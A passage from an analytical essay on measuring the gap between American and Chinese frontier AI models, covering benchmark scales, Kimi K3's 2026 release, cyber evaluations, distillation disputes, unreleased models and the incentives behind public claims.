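This percentage has no useful meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. According to Tunguz, an investor who uses Arena's ratings, each model starts at 1,000 points. If Arena started them at zero instead, users' preferences would be the same, but every rating would be 1,000 points lower and the same lead would be 39 / 464, or 8.4%. If it started them at 2,000, the lead would be 1.6%.

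The difference in points does have a meaning. The chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Users would therefore choose Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed about 56% of the time. The gap was much larger in May 2023, when GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune. By the same formula, users would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. Stanford was right that the gap in users' preferences had narrowed greatly.

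The American lead looks larger when measured in time. Stanford HAI gives the top American rating as 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a rise of 98 points in 13 months. If the rise was steady, American models took about five months to gain 39 points, the size of the "2.7%" gap. A five-month lag is within the range that other testers found.

Arena also measures something different from CAISI's tests. Many of its users ask questions that both models can answer well, so their choice between the answers may depend on style or length. Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model on Arena by 39 points and led V4 in CAISI's evaluation by 199. The two scales are similar, since 200 points multiply the odds by about 3.2 on Arena and by 3 on CAISI's scale. The Chinese models were different, but most of the contrast probably comes from the tasks, because hard problems show differences in ability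 more clearly than ordinary conversation does.

The Stanford survey mentions several of these weaknesses. It cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site, and it reports that the share of invalid questions in nine well-known benchmarks ranged from 2% to 42%. These warnings appear in the same chapter as the 2.7% figure, but the excerpts that reached newspapers were mostly about the closing gap.

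### How a gap can grow and shrink at the same time

Analysts disagree about both the size of the gap and whether it is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided recent AI history into three eras and chose separate benchmarks for each. They argued that a benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because developers work on it until nearly all good models do well. They concluded that open-weight models had caught up with the first closed model of each era about twice as fast as in the era before. OpenAI's first reasoning model led for eight and a half months, while Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as the start of the agent era, led for less than five.

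Yet *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025. Both findings could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long rivals took to match one important model. American companies kept releasing better models during that time, so the distance to the newest one could still grow. The claim that the catch-up time halves with each era is also weaker than it sounds, because it is based on three eras and on benchmarks that the analysts chose partly by taste.

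Even a single index can show the gap narrowing in months while it widens in points. On Epoch AI's scale, China's lag was at its measured maximum of 14 months in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came out about 3 points behind the best American model. In late April 2026, the lag was about five months, but Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap in points grew because the American frontier had sped up, from about 6 points a year before reasoning models to 14 a year afterwards, so each month of lag came to represent a larger difference in ability.

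*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why similar measures can show opposite trends in the gap between two developers, one whose computing power grows very quickly and one whose computing power grows more slowly. If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap must eventually shrink to nothing because both developers approach the limit. If it has no upper limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

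One of their examples is the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete. Suppose a task has n steps, and a model fails the task if it gets any step wrong. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. The table shows what happens if the leader's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the rival's falls from 2% to 0.4%.

| | Leader, earlier | Rival, earlier | Leader, later | Rival, later |
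|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90% | 82% | 99% | 96% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 69 steps | 34 steps | 693 steps | 173 steps |

On the 10-step task, the rival narrows the gap from about 9 percentage points to 3. The leader's advantage measured by the longest task grows from twofold to fourfold. Both results follow from the same error rates, so an observer could truthfully report either trend.

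The better measure depends on what people need the models for. A company that wants help with short tasks, and checks each result, will soon have little reason to pay for the leading model, while the leader's advantage may grow for a company that wants to hand over weeks of work. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about chess. Programs can keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat a world champion, so more strength doesn't matter to someone who only wants to beat people.

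Their result concerns the long run, and doesn't show whether the gap between the United States and China is now growing or shrinking. It also holds only if both developers' computing power keeps growing exponentially or in a similar way. But it gives a reason to report lags in months. Converting a test's scores to another scale, such as from error rates to task lengths, doesn't change the date on which the leader first reached the rival's level, so the backward-looking lag stays the same as long as nobody fits a trend line to the scores. Changing the tasks can still change the lag, as it did for V4.

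## How single model releases move opinion: Kimi K3 in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese models released about a month apart persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up with the United States in AI. By late November, the news was about delays at the two companies that made them. Opinion changed much more during those months than most measurements of the gap did.

### GLM-5.2 in June

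Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by appearing to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at long tasks with software tools. Opus 4.8 had come out on 28 May, so a real match would have meant a lag of only a few weeks. The same month, David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead.

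*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best American models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

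Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind on AISI's tests. The gap had therefore narrowed, at least in cybersecurity, but it was still months long.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists only two models with higher scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than those two.

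Axios declared the American lead gone the next day, relying mainly on users' votes at Arena. K3 ranked first there for building the visible parts of websites. It had 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, users would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, on which some American models scored close to 90%.

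Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk to almost "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's results seemed to support him. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the company's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or work with software tools, and none of the 35 tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics.

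Other people were impressed by K3 but saw no sudden leap. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind, and at least four. He quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, who thought K3 was roughly on the existing trend. He also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who found it about as good at programming as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026.

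Early opinion of K3 depended on the first results available. Arena's votes came in within a day, but harder tests took longer, and Moonshot's servers were so busy that few people could try K3 on their own work. Some later results were at least as good for K3. On 21 July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, although it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

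### The British and American cyber tests

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, Kimi K3 had to write an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. A full exploit lets the attacker run any program on the target.

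The institutes also ran the simulated network attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Overall exploit score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The overall score includes credit for partial progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American score and GLM-5.2's result on full exploits.

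Chance can't explain the difference in full exploits. The leading American models succeeded on about half the tasks, and if K3 had been as likely to succeed, 41 failures in a row would have been practically impossible. But K3 may still be able to write a full exploit occasionally. With a 5% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 41 about 12% of the time (0.95⁴¹).

K3 could also complete the whole network attack, but not reliably. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

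The institutes called their results preliminary. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what American companies can build, not what ordinary customers can use. They also estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the exploit benchmark alone and did not convert the estimate into months behind the American models. The tests are good evidence that K3 was well behind in one important field, but they don't show how far behind it was in general.

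### Estimates of Kimi K3's lag

scaling01 published the most detailed estimates of K3's general lag:

| Measure | Lag in months | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 | The index's chosen mix of tasks measures general ability |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 | The same, with smooth progress |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 | K3's preliminary score is right |
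| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 | The same, with smooth progress |
| Looking forward, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 | Moonshot keeps improving at the same rate |
| Looking forward, Z.ai's trend | 8.8 | Z.ai keeps improving at the same rate |
| Looking forward, all Chinese models | 11 | The national trend continues |

The shortest of scaling01's estimates put K3 about a month and a half behind American models. He based it on the ages of the American models just above and below K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, which were Fable 5, at 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, at 49 days old. But agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of that index, and he considered it a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

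Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3 on its index, so scaling01 estimated one from early results, some of them Moonshot's own. He got 155.5 points, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in February and March.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months gives only the ages of the two neighbouring models and assumes that K3's score is exactly right, so it is not a margin of error. Epoch AI measured the frontier's pace at about 14 points a year. At that pace, the 4.3 points of uncertainty in K3's score equal more than three and a half months of progress.

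The forward-looking figures estimate how long Chinese companies would need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They count from its announcement on 7 April, more than three months before K3 appeared. The 8.6 months estimated for Moonshot would therefore end on 23 December, only about five months after K3's release. Anthropic's staff had been using some version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and counting from then would add about six weeks to each figure. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview either, and scaling01 estimated a score of 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index.

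Axios contrasted K3 with CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But CAISI had used its own tests, while Axios relied on Arena's votes. The gap changed much less when measured on the same index at both dates. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 was about 2.2 months behind in April, compared with 1.5 months for K3. On the Epoch index, the gap was about five months for both the best Chinese model in April and K3 in July.

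### The release cycle

Even a perfectly steady rival can seem to catch up and fall behind again, because the lag usually falls only when the rival releases a model. Suppose a rival releases one every six months, and each new model matches the frontier of five months earlier. Meanwhile the leader keeps improving:

| Time | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|
| Release day | 5 months |
| Three months later | 8 months |
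| Just before the next release | 11 months |
| Next release day | 5 months |

The rival appears to gain six months overnight, although the trend has not changed and the average lag is still eight months. In general, if a rival releases a model every T months and each is L months behind on release day, the lag varies between L and L + T and averages L + T/2.

Most headlines appear on or just after release day, when the lag is shortest. No announcement follows when the lag later passes eight months. A reader who follows only the headlines will think the usual lag is five months, and may read each new release as a sudden advance. thezvi lists ten occasions between DeepSeek's R1 and K3 when people could have announced that China was catching up. Nine followed the release of a Chinese product, and the tenth followed GPT-5, an American model that disappointed many people.

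The average national lag can also fall when more companies compete, even if none of them gets better at building AI. If two equally good Chinese companies each release a model every six months, three months apart, the lag varies between five and eight months and averages six and a half. That average is a month and a half shorter than with one company, and catch-up headlines appear twice as often.

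A new model should change an opinion only if it is closer to the frontier than expected for a model on its release day. If K3 was about five months behind, it was near the low end of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months, where a strong new release should be. thezvi notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

K3's rank fell after its release, as one would expect. By mid-September it was ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported the fall in a 2026 article on ABC News, but the headline was "As the world debates the risks of AI ...".

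Some of the narrowing was real and not an effect of the release cycle. AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and both figures compare models by their release dates.

### How distillation ties a rival to the leader

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. Companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

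Distillation makes the student's progress depend on the teacher's. For example, suppose the leader gains one point a month. The rival gains half a point through its own work, and distillation closes another tenth of the remaining gap each month:

Rival's monthly gain = 0.5 + 0.1 × gap

When the gap is five points, the rival gains 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point a month, the same as the leader, so the gap stays at five points, or five months. On a chart, the two companies seem equally capable of making progress, although the rival alone could manage only half the leader's speed.

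If the leader blocks distillation, the rival slows to half a point a month, and the gap grows to eight points after six months. If the rival instead gets within one point of the leader, it has little left to copy and gains only 0.6 points a month, so the gap widens again. A forecaster who extends the trend from fast catching-up may therefore wrongly predict that the rival will overtake the leader. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the Epoch index.

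In practice, a student model can learn some skills more easily than others during distillation. A company can also combine what it copies with its own discoveries and build a model that surpasses the teacher model in some fields.

### How much distillation there was, and how much it helped

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot partly by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It also said that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

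The later figures were much larger. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases up to August. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their own customers' conversations through Claude and trained on Claude's replies. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) puts the number of exchanges linked to Moonshot at more than 23 million.

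Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Washington think tank SCSP, calls the earlier counts allegations by the provider. The counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, though it may know more about its own traffic than anyone else.

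AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found distillation had spread from universities to industry. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion, or 1% of the text in DeepSeek V3's main training. That is far too little to build a model from scratch, but a small amount of excellent text can greatly improve a model that has already learned from ordinary text.

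Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5's best answers to improve K3. Fable 5 was 37 days old when K3 appeared, so it could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Older Claude models could have contributed earlier.

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber results are a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. scaling01 had made the same argument before the joint British and American results came out, which makes it more persuasive than an explanation invented afterwards, although he already knew that GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern.

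K3's results in other subjects weaken the argument. It also did badly at advanced mathematics, which those safeguards do not block, so it may simply have struggled with very hard problems. thezvi reports that K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on a computational biology test in which Fable 5 refused most of the questions. If K3 had depended mainly on Fable 5's answers, it should have done poorly there.

Officials and experts disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, data and model design. Dean Ball also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His view deserves some extra weight because he works for OpenAI, which has accused Moonshot of trying to copy its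 models. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores alone cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by copying.

### From a record low to reported delays

In early October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the financial research service Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to a record low of about 3%. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the service had already announced a record low of 6% for June, after the release of GLM-5.2.

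The 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). If full marks are 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6. The same results therefore also mean that DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points, which sounds less like parity. The Bloomberg analyst, Robert Lea, warned that such rankings change.

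Both record lows in the gap followed a Chinese release, so the release cycle probably affected their timing. The cycle would explain why the gap widened again between releases, but not why the gap on release day kept shrinking. Chinese models were getting closer on this benchmark, though that may be partly because scores near the top have less room to rise.

Seven weeks later, on 26 November, Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said new American chip rules could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

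Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them avoid the ban on importing the chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that such chips had been crucial to K3. Since 19 November, an overseas data centre has needed an American licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. With that many chips, the main training of DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about five months instead of less than two, and K3 is about four times as large as V3.

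Moonshot usually released a major model every six months. Reuters' sources said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. In the release-cycle example, doubling the interval to twelve months raises the average lag from eight months to eleven, even if each new model is still five months behind on release day. But other Chinese companies could fill the gap between releases.

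Constantin reports that Moonshot was already looking for computing power in Europe and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Z.ai had partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. On 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4.

These reports support the view that distillation had been useful, since safeguards against it would not delay labs that gained nothing from it. But they rest on a few anonymous sources, who warned only that Moonshot might face a longer delay. Treating one late model as proof that the gap will keep growing would repeat the mistake many people made after Ernie Bot's poor launch.

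### Which July judgments have held up

The claim that the American lead was gone has proved the least accurate. K3 never led the Artificial Analysis index, and within two months eight models ranked above it. Axios had correctly added that new American systems might restore some of that lead.

Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" was a reasonable description of one index, where K3 was about six weeks behind, but not of AI in general. SCSP quotes later Epoch scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3, a gap of a little over four months at a rate of 14 points a year. In July, scaling01 had put the gap at 4.5 points, so the extra results hardly changed it.

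The judgment that K3 was an excellent model, several months behind and close to the existing trend, has held up best. Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month gap, made before K3's release, also looks reasonable as an average over the release cycle, though it is high for the day a model is released.

It is too soon to judge the forecasts of when China will match Mythos Preview, because as of early December the first of scaling01's central dates, 23 December for Moonshot, has not arrived. Even on Moonshot's usual schedule, K4 would not be due until about mid-January, so that date will probably be wrong unless the company releases something else first. Mid-January would still fall within his 90% range, which runs to 22 February, but mid-2027 would not. Checking the forecast will also require rescoring both models on the same version of the index, because K3's score has risen by more than two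 points since July while its rank against Fable 5 has not changed.

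## Why private assessments differ from public ones

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American public but not President Eisenhower, whose intelligence agencies had estimated almost two years earlier that the Soviets could have a satellite in orbit by 1958. Similarly, AI companies today know about models that the public has never used.

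Insiders and outsiders can disagree because insiders keep evidence to themselves (*secrecy*), because insiders publish only the evidence that helps them (*selective disclosure*), or because people read the same evidence differently (*sincere disagreement*). Publishing everything would end a disagreement caused by secrecy, but it might do nothing to resolve a sincere one.

### Sputnik

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, trace the warnings through declassified documents. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. In May CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Eisenhower on U-2 photographs of a second Soviet missile site, where CIA analysts suspected preparations for a satellite launch. The CIA has an interest in showing that it did not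 fail, but these documents predate Sputnik's launch, so they don't reflect hindsight.

Most of the warnings concerned what the Soviets could do. In a 1958 review, the CIA acknowledged that it had named the right year but "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". That was a little harsh, because the March estimate also said the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first. The agencies were less sure of the exact date. In July 1957 Dulles wrote that his staff lacked the evidence to give a probability for any date. A CIA report on 30 September gave the impression that a launch was not close, and Sputnik went up four days later.

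Secrecy explains only part of the public's surprise, because the Soviets had announced their plans. In 1955 they said they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months". Most Americans either missed these statements or did not believe them.

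Some CIA officials did not believe the Soviet announcements either. Eloise Page, whose unit collected scientific intelligence, recalled asking Colonel Jack White that July to send policymakers a warning. White refused because the information came from the Soviets, whose public statements he did not trust. Page bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen, and won. They worked for the same agency and had the same reports, so their disagreement was sincere. Page may have remembered the evidence as stronger than it was. She said her unit had the dates by May, but the earliest report Ryan and Keeley found naming September or October was from July.

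Many Americans concluded from Sputnik that the Soviets would soon be able to hit the United States with nuclear missiles. Eisenhower was calmer, partly because U-2 photographs suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. But he could not release the photographs without admitting that American planes were secretly flying over the Soviet Union. At a press conference on 9 October he said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but did not mention the photographs. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he decided against it.

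Without the photographs, the public could not tell whether Eisenhower was well informed or complacent. He also had a reason to play Sputnik down, because in 1955 his administration had chosen a rocket that suited its scientific goals over an Army rocket that could have been ready a year earlier. His calm about missiles proved justified, although his own agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force over the next few years.

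Eisenhower was wrong about how Americans would react to Sputnik. He could not have learned this from secret evidence about Soviet rockets, but several advisers had warned him. In 1954 the CIA official Richard Bissell recommended that the United States launch a satellite first for the sake of prestige. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower thought prestige mattered less than science and military secrecy. His private assessment of Soviet technology was much better than the public's, but he judged American opinion poorly.

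### Unreleased AI models

Outsiders usually estimate how far a rival is behind in AI by comparing it only with released models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders can observe a model's release but not its use inside a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that the abilities of the best unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

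A company can be weeks ahead of what the public sees, as Anthropic was with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company offered it to more than 50 other organisations for defensive work, and some had already been using it for several weeks (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

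Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public first got a model of about the same ability, when the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Fable 5 blocks some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a few trusted partners. Outsiders who test Fable 5 therefore still cannot see everything the model can do in those fields.

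A delay before release changes the measured lag only if one company waits longer than the other:

Real lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose a rival releases a model that matches one the leader released five months ago. If the leader kept its model internal for three months before release and the rival kept its own for one, the real lag is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months. If both had waited equally long, the public lag of five months would be correct.

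A stronger secret model increases the gap in ability, and usually the forward-looking lag, but not the backward-looking lag. scaling01 notes that Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was nowhere near as good. That lag depends on when OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex, the closest match to K3, ready for use, which outsiders do not know.

A few other delays are public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Counting from the start of those six months would lengthen the longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI found from 14 months to as much as 20. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 and the Chinese developer may also have waited before releasing its model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*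 (2025, revised 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

These delays may become longer. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One thought a company might keep its largest model to itself and sell smaller models distilled from it, partly to stop competitors from copying the original.

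scaling01 believes that K3 looked close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their best models. He supposed in July that they had finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals, so a stronger model did follow, but this does not show that it was ready in July. Anyone can explain away a rival's success by imagining that the leader has something better in reserve. The argument is much stronger when a company publishes the date on which its staff began using a model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

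### What Chinese developers have said about their own position

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, so outsiders can see more of what they have. But Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance, which runs China's most popular chatbot, keeps most of its models proprietary. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China mentioned speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop giving their models away because training was becoming so expensive.

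Little is publicly known about how long Chinese companies hold finished models before releasing them. DeepSeek mentioned R1 in a technical report almost four weeks before releasing it, so the delay is not always zero. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add about a month to the real lag.

At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, leading Chinese developers discussed the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones in the next three to five years. Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put it at "below 20 percent" and thought even 20 percent was very optimistic. Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* contrasts this estimate with a year of headlines celebrating Chinese AI.

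Lin's main reason was that he thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, according to OODA Loop. If the leader's effective computing power grows sixteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a tenfold shortage would by itself put a rival about 10 months behind, and a hundredfold shortage about 20 months. Most testers found shorter lags for Chinese models in 2026. Chinese companies may have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, distilling American models, or using their chips more efficiently.

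The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Zhipu founder Tang Jie warned at the same summit that the gap might be growing. One of his reasons, according to Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S*, was that American companies had undisclosed models. He therefore worried that Chinese developers were also comparing themselves with American models that were no longer the most advanced.

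DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been open about his company's main weakness. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, quoted him as saying that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and that "money has never been the problem for us."

These admissions are fairly good evidence because they were awkward for the people who made them. Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, so Tang had a reason to sound confident. Liang's remark helps Americans who want to keep the chip controls, and Gorman quoted it for that purpose. But Chinese developers may also gain from looking weak. A company that complains of a shortage may get more help from the Chinese government, and one that seems far behind may attract fewer American restrictions.

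Kimi K3, released six months after the summit, did not prove Lin wrong. He was forecasting whether a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders, and K3 did not put one ahead. His forecast runs until at least 2029. If he had meant exactly 20% over five years, with the same chance each year, the chance in any one year would be about 4%.

### What American laboratories expected before DeepSeek R1

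There is much less evidence of what American laboratories privately thought about DeepSeek before January 2025. The closest thing to a private estimate comes from OpenAI, which described a lead of four to six months to officials before releasing its first reasoning model. The officials included some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, according to the Washington Times. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled the estimate in June 2025, after DeepSeek had caught up, so she may have remembered it as more exact than it was.

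OpenAI's estimate was much shorter than Eric Schmidt's public estimate of two or three years, but OpenAI's covered all competitors, so the company may still have agreed with him about China. OpenAI knew how its own model worked and could judge how hard it would be to copy, but it could not tell from this who would copy it. At least one insider, Jack Clark of Anthropic, had publicly taken DeepSeek seriously since its V2 model.

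### Who gains from a large or a small gap

People who make public claims about Chinese AI often want something from the government. Transformer has collected many examples, and the table includes several of them.

| Date | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | It would overtake American companies if rules held them back | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
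| 2021 | A US commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its progress should worry all Americans | More research and military spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding | It was "years, not months" behind | Regulation of AI |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, White House | R1 showed that the race was very competitive | Support for repealing President Biden's AI order |
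| July 2026 | David Sacks, presidential adviser | K3 was "concerning" | Fewer rules on models and data centres |
| July 2026 | Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | It was 6 to 8 months behind | A cut-off from American chips, and a ban on Chinese models in American business |

An official who investigated Altman's claim concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the American military, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake in the AI race, and soon afterwards started a fund that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

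Some groups also benefit when a rival's AI looks weak. People who want to regulate AI can argue that the United States has time to do so, and officials who designed the chip controls can say that the controls are working. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge more if customers think Chinese models are much less capable than American ones. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the ability of American models for a fraction of the price.

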